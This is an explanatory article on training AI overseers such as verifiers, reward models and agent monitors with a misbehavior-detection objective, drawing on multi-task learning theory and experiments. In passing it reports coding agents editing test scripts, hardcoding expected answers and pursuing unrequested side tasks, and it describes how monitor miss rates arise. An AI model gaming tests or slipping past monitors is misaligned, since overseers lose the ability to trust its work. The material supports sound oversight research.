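# When adding a misbehavior-detection objective to a trained overseer helps or hurts

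## What a trained overseer is and how a detection objective is added

An overseer is a language model that judges, scores, criticizes or monitors the work of another AI system. Developers use overseers because AI systems now produce more code, proofs and activity logs than people have time to read. Some overseers are general-purpose models working from a written prompt. A trained overseer has had further training for the job, and that training can have two objectives. The task objective rewards the overseer for solving the task, or for scoring or improving work on it. The detection objective rewards it for correctly flagging bad work or bad conduct.

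Developers can train an overseer on either objective or on both. When one model trains on both, the two objectives change the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so training on one objective can change performance on the other. Researchers call this effect transfer, which is positive if it helps and negative if it hurts.

### Four kinds of overseer

A verifier judges whether a solution is correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built one for grade-school math in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. One model wrote 100 candidate solutions to each problem, the verifier estimated the probability that each was correct, and the system returned the candidate with the highest estimate. The verifier's training labels depended only on the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number by bad reasoning was labeled correct.

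A critic writes feedback on a piece of work. In *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an actor model answers a question, a critic model comments on the answer, and the actor revises it. The critic has to give useful advice and correctly judge whether the original answer was right. Xi and colleagues score these judgments by discrimination accuracy, or how often they are correct.

A reward model gives a score that developers use to rank outputs or to train another model. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read a mathematical proof, list its problems and grade it 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic was sound but it had minor errors, or 0 if it had a fatal flaw. They then used the grades as the reward for training another model to write proofs. The grading model is both a reward model and a verifier, because these names describe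 what an overseer is used for, and one model can have several uses.

A monitor reads the transcript or internal states of an AI agent (a model that works through a task by running commands and editing files) and flags misbehavior. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained monitors on transcripts of coding agents. The monitor had to answer "0" if the agent did only what the user had asked and "1" if it also carried out a side task that nobody had requested.

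### Misbehavior and ordinary error

Suppose an agent has to write a program that passes a set of tests. An honest agent may write a buggy program and fail, which is an ordinary error. Another agent may edit the tests so that any program passes, which is misbehavior whether or not its program works.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, recorded a case of this kind. They gave agents hard programming problems in a folder where the agents could open and change the test files. In one run, Google's Gemini modified the testing script before its last test run, but its solution was correct even by the original script. A verifier that checks only the solution would pass this run, and it would be right about the solution.

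Honest failure was far more common than clear cheating in these experiments. On 145 problems with unambiguous tests, legitimate but incorrect solutions made up 21% of runs by OpenAI's Codex, 35% by Anthropic's Claude Code and 37% by Gemini. Writing the expected answers into the program or altering the tests accounted for about 2% at most for each agent. An overseer trained on right-or-wrong labels for such runs would therefore learn from very few examples of clear misbehavior. About a fifth of Claude Code's solutions fell into a gray area because they used heuristics, such as searching small inputs properly but returning a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues classed these as misaligned behavior but not as reward hacking, the usual term for gaming a test or score.

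Because conduct is hard to label, researchers often measure a proxy. *SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking as the gap between an agent's pass rates on visible and hidden tests. Gabor and colleagues also tried hidden tests and found errors in both directions. Some honest programs missed one edge case and looked like cheating, while some heuristic programs passed every test. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that *Truthgate* (2026) builds on, avoids this problem by altering tasks so that no legitimate program can pass, so any pass is evidence of cheating.

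Monitors also differ in what they are meant to flag. Under one of Martin and Roger's prompts, the monitor must look for evidence of an unrelated task, and "mistakes and inaccuracies are not enough". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that blocks risky actions by a coding agent. That monitor should block both overeager behavior, such as using a password the agent happened to find, and honest mistakes, such as deleting a shared resource in the belief that it was a test copy. A good score for it therefore reflects more than the ability to detect misbehavior.

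### How training adds a detection objective

In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model inputs paired with the outputs they want, and training makes those outputs more probable. It does this by lowering the loss, which here is the negative log-probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the desired output. For a detector, the desired output can be a single token, "Yes" or "No".

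In reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, the model attempts the same prompt several times, a program compares each result with a reference and assigns a reward, and training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more probable. The model needs no example responses to imitate. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this procedure to train both solving and checking. For solving, the prompt is a math problem and the reward depends on the answer. For checking, the prompt is a problem plus a proposed answer, and the reward depends on whether the model's verdict on that answer is right.

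The simplest way to train on both objectives is to add the losses:

L = L_task + λ L_detect

The weight λ sets how much the detection loss counts. At λ = 0 the model trains on the task alone, at λ = 1 the two losses have equal weight, and at a very large λ detection dominates. In reinforcement learning, developers add weighted rewards in the same way.

Papers weight the two losses differently. Cobbe and colleagues added them unweighted and used equal amounts of data for each. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, multiplied the solving term by λ, so in their notation λ = 0 means detection only. Shao and colleagues rewarded their proof writer both for the proof, with a weight of 0.76, and for grading its own proof accurately, with a weight of 0.24. In the form above, that is a λ of about 0.32.

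The weight detection gets in practice can also differ greatly from the λ in the formula. Martin and Roger mixed 3,000 detection examples, each with one scored token, into 200,000 general instruction-following examples that averaged about 4,000 tokens. Their loss was an average over tokens, so the 3,000 detection tokens were averaged with about 800 million others, and much of the benefit of detection training disappeared. Multiplying the detection loss by 125 countered the dilution in their smallest model, and so did finishing the detection training before the rest began. So when a paper reports that mixing in another objective hurt detection, the cause may just be dilution.

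Mixed training adds the losses in the same step, as Cobbe and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did. Staged training takes the objectives one after the other. Xi and colleagues trained their critic first on verdicts and then on helpful advice, and they kept a weighted verdict reward in the second stage so that the critic would not lose what it had learned. Alternating training switches back and forth between objectives. In one of Chen and colleagues' methods, the model repeatedly does several steps of solving and then a phase of checking. Shao and colleagues also worked in cycles. They trained the verifier, started the proof writer from the verifier's weights, and then merged both abilities into the starting point for the next verifier.

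All of these methods share weights between the objectives. This makes positive transfer possible, but also gradient conflict, where the gradients of the two objectives push the same weights in opposite directions.

Developers can reduce the sharing by giving each objective its own output head, a final layer that turns the model's internal state into a particular kind of output. A larger head separates the objectives more. In Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, the head was just two numbers that shifted and scaled the model's output for one reserved token, so the objectives still shared almost all of the model. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier reward model with a separate head for writing text. Its developers discarded that head after training, because the text-writing loss was an auxiliary loss, an extra term added for its effect on another objective.

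Using separate models keeps the two tasks furthest apart, since training one model cannot change the other's weights. Cobbe and colleagues used separate models to write and verify solutions so that the writer would not overfit. Incentives can be another reason to use separate models. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a separate agent that approves or denies risky actions by Codex. They argue that the main agent's training rewards finishing the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle.

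OpenAI instead uses the same underlying model to write and review code (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*). But the reviewer that people see is not the reward model used in training. Over-sensitivity is tolerable in a reward model, whereas developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms.

### Measuring detection

Most detectors give each case a score and flag the cases above a threshold. Recall is the share of bad cases that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are right. Some papers report the miss rate, which is one minus recall. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) reports both the miss rate and a "false alarm rate", which is another name for the false-positive rate.

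A detector that flags fewer actions gives fewer false alarms but misses more misbehavior. The fast first stage of Anthropic's monitor blocked 8.5% of benign actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding a second stage, which reasons about whatever the first stage flagged, cut the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test in which the monitor blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The share of misbehavior a monitor catches always depends on which bad cases the testers chose.

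AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is convenient for comparing training methods because it does not depend on how common bad cases are, but it can hide poor performance at the low false-positive rates a deployed monitor needs. Martin and Roger therefore evaluate their strongest classifiers with a variant that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

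An overseer's precision in use depends heavily on how common bad cases are. If 10 of 10,000 transcripts are bad, an overseer with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 9 of the bad transcripts and about 100 of the 9,990 good ones. Only 9 of its roughly 109 flags are correct, a precision of about 8%. On a test set split evenly between good and bad cases, the same overseer would have a precision of about 99%.

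Rare flags are realistic. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues (2026) show 10,000 agent actions, of which 720 went to the reviewing agent and 7 were denied. We learn almost nothing from plain accuracy at such rates, because an overseer that never flagged anything in the example above would be 99.9% accurate.

When bad transcripts are as rare as in the example, a detection objective that leads to over-flagging can easily do more harm than good. If the new objective raised recall from 90% to 95%, the overseer would catch one more bad transcript in every 20,000 transcripts. If it also raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%, people would have to read about 200 more false flags over those 20,000 transcripts.

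### The comparison that would answer the question

A direct test would start with four copies of the same model. One would get no extra training, one would train only on the task, one only on detection, and one on both. The researchers would match data and compute as closely as possible, then measure task skill and detection in all four.

| Question | Comparison | Ability measured |
|---|---|---|
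| Does task training alone produce detection? | Task only vs. no extra training | Detection |
| Does adding a detection objective improve detection? | Both vs. task only | Detection |
| Does the task objective help or hurt a detector? | Both vs. detection only | Detection |
| Does the detection objective help or hurt task skill? | Both vs. task only | Task |
| Does detection training alone teach the task? | Detection only vs. no extra training | Task |

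Results from Chen and colleagues show why the untrained copy matters. They trained one copy of a model to solve math problems and another to check its own solutions, with the same number of steps and the same batch size. Each copy then judged solutions written by a different model, which tested detection of wrong answers, not of misbehavior. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the check-only copy scored 65.7%, the solve-only copy 55.2% and the untrained model 59.8%, so checking practice had added about 6 points and solving practice had taken away nearly 5. In the 7-billion-parameter model, both trained copies gained 4 to 5 points over the untrained model and scored within a point of each other. Without the untrained scores, a reader could credit checking practice with the whole 10.5-point gap in the smaller model and conclude that it did nothing in the larger one.

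Without a task-only arm, researchers may credit the detection objective with gains that came from task training. An overseer trained on both objectives may detect more than the untrained model simply because it got better at the task. Researchers also can't measure how much the detection objective reduced task skill. Without a detection-only arm, a gain in detection over task-only training is hard to interpret, since a model that practices detection will usually get better at it. The two objectives may have helped each other, or they may have interfered and made the gain smaller. If no model is trained on both, transfer between the single objectives is only suggestive evidence of what happens when they are trained together.

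Cobbe and colleagues found that a verifier trained both to write solutions and to predict whether they are correct did better than one trained only to predict correctness. This is good evidence that practice at writing solutions helps a model recognize wrong ones, but it doesn't show whether training to recognize wrong solutions also improves the ones the model writes.

Matching the training arms is hard. If the total training budget is fixed, a model trained on both objectives gets half as much practice at each, but if the practice per objective is fixed, it gets twice as much training overall. A careful study would run both versions or add unrelated data to the single-objective arms. Martin and Roger included an arm trained on unrelated data, in which the model learned to tell positive from negative movie reviews. This arm did surprisingly well on a test of detecting whether a model was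 secretly working on a math problem while answering a biology question. They attribute part of the gain to the starting model's badly calibrated scores on that test. Without the movie-review arm, a similar gain from harm-detection data could have been mistaken for the result of learning about misbehavior.

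## What theory predicts when two objectives share one model

The theory of shared weights comes from multi-task learning, which means training one model on several tasks at once. Part of the theory describes a single training step, and part describes how well the finished model does on new cases. Researchers developed it on small or simplified models, mostly for regression and classification, so experiments have to check its predictions about overseers.

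### What one training step does

The gradient of a loss lists its slope with respect to each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the weights a small distance the other way. Call the gradient of the task loss g_t and the gradient of the detection loss g_d. If a developer trains on L_task + λ L_detect with step size η, one step moves the weights by −η(g_t + λ g_d). For a small step, the effect on the task loss is roughly the dot product of g_t with that movement:

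change in L_task ≈ −η(|g_t|² + λ g_t·g_d)

The |g_t|² term is the progress task training would make alone. The g_t·g_d term is the side effect of detection training, and it equals |g_t| × |g_d| × the cosine of the angle between the gradients. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two gradients conflicting when this cosine is negative. Conflict slows task learning, but the task loss rises only when λ g_t·g_d is below −|g_t|².

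Suppose |g_t| = 1, |g_d| = 3 and the cosine is −0.5, so g_t·g_d = −1.5. The same formula with g_t and g_d swapped gives the change in the detection loss.

| λ | Change in task loss | Change in detection loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −η | +1.5η |
| 1/6 | −0.75η | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.25η | −3η |
| 2/3 | 0 | −4.5η |
| 1 | +0.5η | −7.5η |

At equal weights (λ = 1), the step makes the model worse at the task, but any λ between 1/6 and 2/3 improves both objectives even though their gradients conflict. Training on the task alone makes detection worse. The harm at λ = 1 depends on both the conflict and the detection gradient being three times as long as the task gradient. If both gradients had length 1 and the angle between them stayed the same, the equal-weight step would lower the task loss by 0.5η.

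Yu and colleagues also argue, more generally, that conflict between gradients does little harm unless one gradient is much larger than the other and the loss has high curvature, meaning that its slope changes quickly along the step. The first-order formula above treats the slope as constant, so when curvature is high it can overestimate the gain for the dominant objective and underestimate the damage to the other. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) reports curvature on the order of a million in an image model trained on two objectives, enough to make the formula inaccurate even for a small step.

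As a remedy, Yu and colleagues propose removing from each gradient the part that opposes the other. In the example at λ = 1, the task would then gain 0.75η instead of losing 0.5η, and detection would still gain 6.75η.

### Why one step does not settle the outcome

An auxiliary loss can help at one point in training and conflict with the main loss at another, because gradients change as the weights move. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a single weight θ, a main loss of (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss of θ². At θ = −20 both losses fall as θ rises, so the auxiliary loss speeds up learning. At θ = 5 the gradients point in opposite directions. Du and colleagues suggest using the auxiliary gradient only while its cosine with the main gradient is not negative, and they prove that training with small enough steps still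 reaches a local minimum of the main loss. They also warn that a negative cosine at one step doesn't show that the auxiliary loss slows learning overall.

Some conflict is normal late in training. The sum of the two losses in this example is lowest at θ = 5, where their gradients cancel. At any minimum of a joint loss, g_t = −λ g_d, so the two gradients are either both zero or directly opposed. A model with enough capacity may bring both close to zero, while a model with too little has to trade one loss off against the other.

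A bigger limitation is that the formula describes training loss, whereas developers care about performance on new cases. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, often opposes the task gradient and raises training loss, yet it can improve performance on new data by reducing overfitting. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *ForkMerge* that a conflicting auxiliary task can work in the same way. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) found in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* that models with equal training loss can perform differently on new data, and that the amount of conflict did not predict which would do better.

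Jiang and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of negative transfer. It is weak if the auxiliary task hurts at the chosen λ but not at some other positive λ, and strong if it hurts at every positive λ. Distinguishing the two requires testing more than one value of λ.

### How sharing can help

In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) attributes the benefits of training on several tasks to the way their gradients add up in shared layers. If two objectives depend on the same feature of the input, such as whether a program handles an empty list, and their labels have independent noise, the model has two sources of evidence about that feature. Averaging two such signals halves the variance of the noise if they are equally noisy. The better evidence also makes it easier to learn which parts of the input matter for the feature.

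A second task can help even without noise. Caruana, in *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation*, describes tasks whose labels depend on a shared feature in different examples. If one label depends on the feature only when some condition A is false, and another only when A is true, a model trained on both learns about the feature from every example. A feature can also be easy to learn from one task and hard to learn from another. The second task can then use what the shared layers learned from the first, which Caruana calls eavesdropping. Both effects help only when one task has too little data to learn the feature well.

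Even when two tasks share a good solution, joint training may not find it. In one of Caruana's constructed tests, task 1 could settle into solution A or B, and task 2 into A or C. When neither task favored one solution over the other, joint training usually found A, which suited both. But when task 1 strongly favored B, that pulled training away from A, and task 2 usually ended up in C.

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, shows that when T related tasks can all use the same features, the number of examples needed per task scales as a + b/T, where a is the number needed if the right features were already known and b measures the complexity of the possible feature sets. Ignoring constants, if a is 100 and b is 10,000, one task alone needs 10,100 examples, two tasks need 5,100 each, and a hundred tasks need 200 each. An overseer with only two objectives can therefore reduce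 the examples each objective needs for learning features by at most half.

*The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) gives a bound on the average error across tasks. One term is for learning the shared representation and shrinks as tasks are added. Another is for learning each task's own predictor and shrinks only with more examples per task. Suppose the inputs spread evenly over d dimensions but only K features matter. With very many tasks, the bound is then about √(K/d) times the standard bound for learning each task separately. For 10 useful features in 1,000 dimensions, that is a tenth. If K is close to d, joint training barely improves the bound. Because the bound covers only the average, one task could get worse while the others improve.

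An extra objective can also help by acting as a regularizer, meaning that it discourages overfitting, even if it teaches the model nothing relevant. Alrashdi, Dhifallah and Sifaou (2026) prove in *Asymptotic Behavior of Multi–Task Learning* that, for simple models with Gaussian inputs, joint training becomes equivalent to ordinary training with extra regularization terms as the problem grows large. These terms depend on how similar the tasks are. In their setup, each task keeps its own weights and a penalty draws these toward the average, which is looser sharing than an overseer normally has.

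A gain from joint training does not prove that two objectives are related, because even a noise task can regularize the model. Caruana tested for this by shuffling the extra labels among the training examples, so that the labels were the same overall but no longer matched their examples. The benefit disappeared in all three of his applications. The movie-review arm in Martin and Roger's study of monitors is a similar control.

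### How sharing can hurt

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, study a model simple enough to solve. A shared module compresses each input to r numbers, and every task has its own output head that combines those numbers into a prediction. Their theory assumes regression with squared loss and either a linear model or one with a ReLU, a nonlinearity that replaces negative values with zero.

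If r is at least the number of tasks, the linear model can give each task its own number. It then has an optimal solution in which every task gets the same answer as it would alone, so the tasks neither help nor hurt one another. If r is smaller, some tasks have to share a number.

With two objectives and r = 1, the shared module computes a single weighted sum of the inputs, and each head can only rescale that sum or flip its sign. Let c be the cosine between the ideal weights for the task and those for detection. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and both objectives have equal data and equally strong signals, the best compromise captures (1 + |c|)/2 of each signal. That is 98% at c = 0.96, 50% at c = 0, and 100% at c = −1, where one head flips the sign. Exactly opposite objectives, such as "score this solution as correct" and "flag this solution as wrong", can therefore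 share the module without losing any signal if they have separate heads.

When one objective has more data, the compromise favors it. If c = 0 and training adds up the errors over all examples, the best shared sum in this model serves only the objective with more examples. Neural networks have a milder version of the problem. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) describes how a much larger task can dominate the gradient updates and leave a smaller one with too little learning signal. More data from a related task can help or hurt. In the two-task linear model of *Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotics for Quantifying Heterogeneous Transfers* (2020), transfer can be positive or negative, depending on the sample sizes and the distance between the tasks.

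Even when two tasks have similar ideal weights, training on one can hurt the other if their inputs vary in different ways. Wu and colleagues simulated pairs of tasks whose ideal weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.96. A source task helped the target when their inputs had the same covariance (pattern of variation). A source with a different covariance hurt the target at small sample sizes and helped only when it had many more examples, because its data contained little information about the directions that mattered most for the target.

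Wu and colleagues also prove that enough source data guarantees a good result for the target, but the guarantee is informative only when the tasks are almost identical. Part of their bound on the relative error in the target's weights is at least six times the sine of the angle between the tasks. At a cosine of 0.96, this part is at least 1.68, so the bound allows an error larger than the weights themselves. It can fall below 0.1 only when the cosine reaches about 0.9999.

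Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, gives a more general limit on sharing. If the shared representation can carry at most C bits about the input, then for two objectives

(information about task label) + (information about detection label) ≤ C + (information the labels share)

Two independent yes-or-no labels, each evenly split, need 2 bits in total, so a 1-bit representation must lose some information about them. If the labels always agree or always disagree, one bit is enough for both. Khan concludes that negative transfer is unavoidable when developers keep adding unrelated tasks without adding capacity, and that giving each task some private capacity relaxes the limit. The inequality is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that a model with plenty of capacity will avoid interference.

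Researchers disagree about whether limiting a shared model's capacity helps. Wu and colleagues argue that the shared module's capacity must be limited for tasks to transfer to each other. Caruana found that restricting capacity usually hurt, and that joint training still helped in networks larger than all the single-task networks combined. Both can be right, because a large model has an optimal solution with no transfer, as Wu and colleagues show, but training doesn't necessarily reach it. Caruana points out that all tasks start out sharing the network's random initial weights, and separate only if training drives them apart. Large language models are closer to Caruana's case, and Wu and colleagues note that their result contrasts with theory about models with far more weights than they need.

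### Predictions for an overseer

To solve a coding problem or spot a wrong solution, a model must understand the problem and what the code does. The theory therefore predicts positive transfer between solving and detecting ordinary errors. Reinforcement learning may also provide a version of Caruana's complementary examples. If every attempt at a hard problem fails, comparing the attempts with the group's average gives no signal for solving, but judging a proposed answer to that problem still gives a signal.

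Detecting misbehavior has less in common with solving tasks. Task skill should help a monitor see that a command rewrites a test file, but training on problems where nothing is forbidden gives almost no signal about whether the user allowed the rewrite. A run can also be correct and still involve misbehavior, as in one that Gabor and colleagues recorded, where Gemini altered the testing script but wrote a correct program. So task training should help an overseer follow what an agent did more than it helps the overseer judge whether the agent was allowed to do it.

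The inputs also differ, since a solver reads a short problem statement and a monitor reads a long transcript written by another model. The covariance argument implies that transfer to monitoring should be stronger when the task objective also uses transcripts, for example by having the overseer score or improve an agent's work.

Many overseers also lack the separate heads that the theory assumes. Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022), in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, describe language models that share every weight between tasks, so the prompt has to specify which task to do. Such an overseer should suffer more interference if "is the answer right?" and "did the agent break a rule?" are worded similarly in its prompts. Interference should also be worse in small models, and in models where developers train only a small add-on such as a low-rank adapter, which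 Khan treats as a channel of limited capacity. Capacity is less likely to be the main constraint in a large model when all its weights are trained. But such a model has already learned many general features in pretraining, so sharing weights between the two objectives helps less.

When misbehavior is rare, the detection objective has little data, so it can benefit most from shared features, but its training signal is also the easiest to outweigh. If 2% of 10,000 training transcripts contain misbehavior, the detector has only 200 bad examples to learn from. A model that ignored the transcripts and always predicted a 2% chance of misbehavior would have an average loss of only 0.14 bits per transcript, compared with 1 bit for always predicting 50% on evenly split labels. Learning to detect misbehavior can therefore reduce the average loss by at most 0.14 bits per transcript, even before accounting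 for the token dilution that Martin and Roger found.

If developers have only 200 bad examples, raising λ or showing each example ten times doesn't give the detector any new ones to learn from, so the theory predicts that it will overfit to the particular agents and tricks it has seen. Repeating bad examples until they make up half the data also inflates the detector's scores. If 2% of real transcripts are bad, a transcript scored at 50% has only about a 2% chance of being bad, so keeping a 50% threshold would likely flag too many good transcripts.

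## Experiments on multi-task training and auxiliary losses in general

Researchers have tested joint training far more often on images, text and robot control than on overseers. None of these experiments includes misbehavior detection as a task, but they test the theory of shared weights by comparing joint training with separate training, and often by measuring the gradients. Most of the classic studies date from before 2025, and newer work on large language models lets us check whether the earlier findings still hold.

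### Which tasks gain from joint training

*Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (Standley, Zamir and colleagues, 2019) trained image networks on every combination of five tasks. The tasks included segmentation (labeling each pixel with the kind of object it shows), edge detection, and predicting surface normals (the directions that visible surfaces face). The paper repeated the experiment with a larger network and with about 5% of the data. The table shows how performance changed when two tasks shared one network instead of each having its own network of half the size.

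| | Small network, full data | Larger network, full data | Larger network, 5% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all pairs | −1.2% | +13.5% | +2.6% |
| Edge detection, when trained with segmentation | −34.6% | +27.8% | −21.9% |
| Average effect of surface normals on the other task | +6.2% | +44.6% | +18.6% |
| Average effect of the other task on surface normals | −4.8% | −4.1% | −2.4% |

Joint training with segmentation badly hurt edge detection in the small network, helped it in the larger one, and hurt it again with less data. Across all task pairs, results in the small network had almost no correlation with those in the larger one (r = 0.08). The gain from a larger network fits the theory that tasks compete for limited capacity. The low-data result is more surprising, because the theory predicts that joint training helps most when data is scarce.

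How much sharing appears to hurt also depends on whether the baseline matches the joint model's total size or the size available to each task. In the small-network experiment, the joint model performed 1.2% worse on average than two half-size networks, which have the same total size, but 7.6% worse than two full-size ones, which give each task the joint model's full size.

Similarity between tasks was a poor predictor of whether they would help each other. Depth and surface normals both describe 3D shape, yet they were not an especially good pair in the small network. Standley and colleagues also compared their results with earlier measurements of how well features learned for one task transfer to another, and found no correlation in any of their experiments. Results from training on tasks in sequence may therefore be of little use for predicting results from training on them together.

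Transfer between two tasks can help one and hurt the other. Training with surface normal prediction improved the other task in 15 of 16 cases, but normal prediction usually got worse. Graffeuille, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Asymmetric Knowledge Transfer in Multi-Task Learning with Self-Auxiliaries*, saw the same pattern on a different dataset. As the tasks shared more layers, depth estimation and segmentation improved and normal prediction got worse. The researchers point out that the angle between two tasks' gradients is symmetric, so it cannot show which task benefits and which is harmed.

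The remedy is to train a temporary copy of the normals task in the other tasks' layers and discard the copy after training. The other tasks then learn from normals without changing the layers that only normals uses. This kept nearly all the benefit of sharing when every task shared up to three layers, but performance on normals still got worse when they shared more.

### Does gradient conflict predict the outcome?

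Jiang and colleagues tested this directly in their ForkMerge study. They used images of the same 345 categories in six styles, such as photographs, paintings and quick line drawings. They first trained a network on one style, the target, and then took many separate single steps, each starting from the same trained weights. Each step used a different random batch and added the gradient from other styles, multiplied by a weight λ between 0 and 1, to the target's gradient. For each step they recorded the cosine between the two gradients and how much better or worse the network did on held-out target images than it did after a step on the target alone.

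The gradient cosine and the gain were not strongly correlated, and some of the worst negative transfer came when the gradients agreed closely. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they replaced the other styles with L2 regularization, a form of weight decay, which supports their view that conflict can reduce overfitting. But most of the cosines were close to zero, so the experiment had few cases of severe conflict, and a single step late in training can't show how conflict affects a whole run.

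The effect depended more on whether the extra data made the training mix more or less like the target's test data. Jiang and colleagues estimated this from the trained network's uncertainty about the test images. When the target was paintings, a small λ made the network more confident and more accurate, while a large λ did the opposite. When the target was line drawings, every positive λ they tried did harm. In the theory section's terms, negative transfer was weak for paintings and strong for line drawings.

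Mueller and colleagues looked for the same link in their 2022 study of language models. They compared models that had a separate output head for each task with models that shared every weight, and found little difference. On MNLI, a large dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, joint training lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 78.2% with separate heads and from 80.6% to 79.0% with full sharing. On RTE, a much smaller dataset of the same kind, it raised accuracy from 61.3% to 65.0% with separate heads and from 59.3% to 68.5% with full sharing. Gradients conflicted in direction about equally in both designs. Their relative sizes differed, but this rarely predicted negative transfer.

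The wording of prompts and labels had clearer effects. The fully shared model's accuracy on RTE fell from 68.5% to 51.0% when the prompt had no marker to identify the task. Accuracy was also lower when different tasks reused the same label words, although the measured gradient conflict stayed the same. These results somewhat support the prediction that interference in an overseer will be worse if its prompts for correctness and misbehavior look alike. Using different words for the two verdicts would be an easy precaution.

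Mueller and colleagues (2024) tracked networks throughout training. In one test, they split a dataset of clothing images in half and trained a network on both halves, with the second half's labels either left intact or shuffled. Adding the second half helped when its labels were real and hurt when they were shuffled. Both effects appeared early, while the training loss was still over a thousand times its final value, so the harm didn't come from conflict stopping the network from finishing its training.

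They also trained models on three target tasks alongside randomly chosen sets of other tasks. Conflict had almost no correlation with accuracy on new data, and for one target, recognizing types of fish, the set with the most conflict gave the best accuracy. More conflict did come with noisier gradients and a sharper loss surface, where small changes to the weights raise the loss more. Earlier work had linked both to poor performance on new data.

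However, their measure of conflict partly reflects the number of tasks, because it is the cosine between the target's gradient and the sum of all the gradients, including the target's own. If the gradients were all equally long and orthogonal to one another, this cosine would be 0.71 with two tasks and 0.22 with twenty, even though no task opposed any other.

These results are consistent with the one-step formula. *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) tested the formula in a model that both interprets and generates images, and reported a correlation of 0.84 between the predicted and observed effects of a small update for one task on the other. Gradient conflict is thus a good predictor of how the next step will change the training loss, even though it is a poor predictor of how well the finished model will handle new cases.

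### Changing the weights as training proceeds

If a developer can't predict the result from the gradients, they can measure performance during training and adjust. Jiang and colleagues' method, ForkMerge, makes two copies of the model at regular intervals. It trains one copy on the target task alone and the other on the target plus the extra tasks. It then averages their weights in several proportions, tests each average on held-out target data, and starts the next round from the best one. If the extra tasks only hurt performance in a round, the method can discard the second copy entirely.

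On the six image styles, separate training gave an average accuracy of 69.8%. Joint training with equal weights gave 63.0%, mostly because accuracy on line drawings fell from 73.0% to 50.8%. ForkMerge reached 71.1%. Simple staged training, in which the network learned all six styles and then specialized in one, came close at 70.4%. But both methods produce a separate model for each style, so these results don't show that one model could do well on all six.

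A developer could use ForkMerge to train a monitor, with task data as the extra data. The method would need enough held-out examples of misbehavior to choose between the averaged models. With only 20 bad transcripts, each additional one caught would raise measured recall by 5 percentage points, so the choice could easily depend on luck.

Gradient surgery, the method of Yu and colleagues, needs no held-out data. At each step it computes the gradient of every objective separately and checks each pair for conflict. When a task gradient g_t conflicts with a detection gradient g_d, the method removes the opposing parts, and the new gradients are

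g_t′ = g_t − (g_t·g_d / |g_d|²) g_d

g_d′ = g_d − (g_t·g_d / |g_t|²) g_t

The method then updates the model using the sum of the resulting gradients. With more than two objectives, it goes through the others in random order. If two gradients don't conflict, it leaves them unchanged.

In the example from the theory section, the gradients have lengths 1 and 3 and a cosine of −0.5. The formulas give g_t′ = g_t + g_d/6 and g_d′ = g_d + 1.5g_t, which add up to 2.5g_t + 1.17g_d. Ordinary training would take the same direction with λ at about 0.47, which is inside the range where both objectives improve. With two objectives, gradient surgery therefore amounts to choosing a new λ and step size at each step.

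Yu and colleagues reported large gains from gradient surgery, especially in reinforcement learning. On ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, a single controller learned all ten with gradient surgery but fewer than half with ordinary training. Ten separate controllers also succeeded eventually, but they needed about 2 million more samples.

The theoretical guarantees are weaker than these results. Yu and colleagues proved that the method converges for two objectives with convex (bowl-shaped) losses, but even then it can stop at a poor solution if the gradients become exactly opposed. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that the random order matters a lot in practice, and takes this as a sign that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be correct.

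### The case for fixed weights

Two studies from 2022 argue that specialized multi-task methods had looked good mainly because researchers hadn't tuned ordinary joint training properly. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) added the losses with equal weights and used standard techniques from single-task training, such as early stopping and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. No specialized method consistently did better on image tasks or in reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that many of these methods work by reducing overfitting, which ordinary regularization does with less computation.

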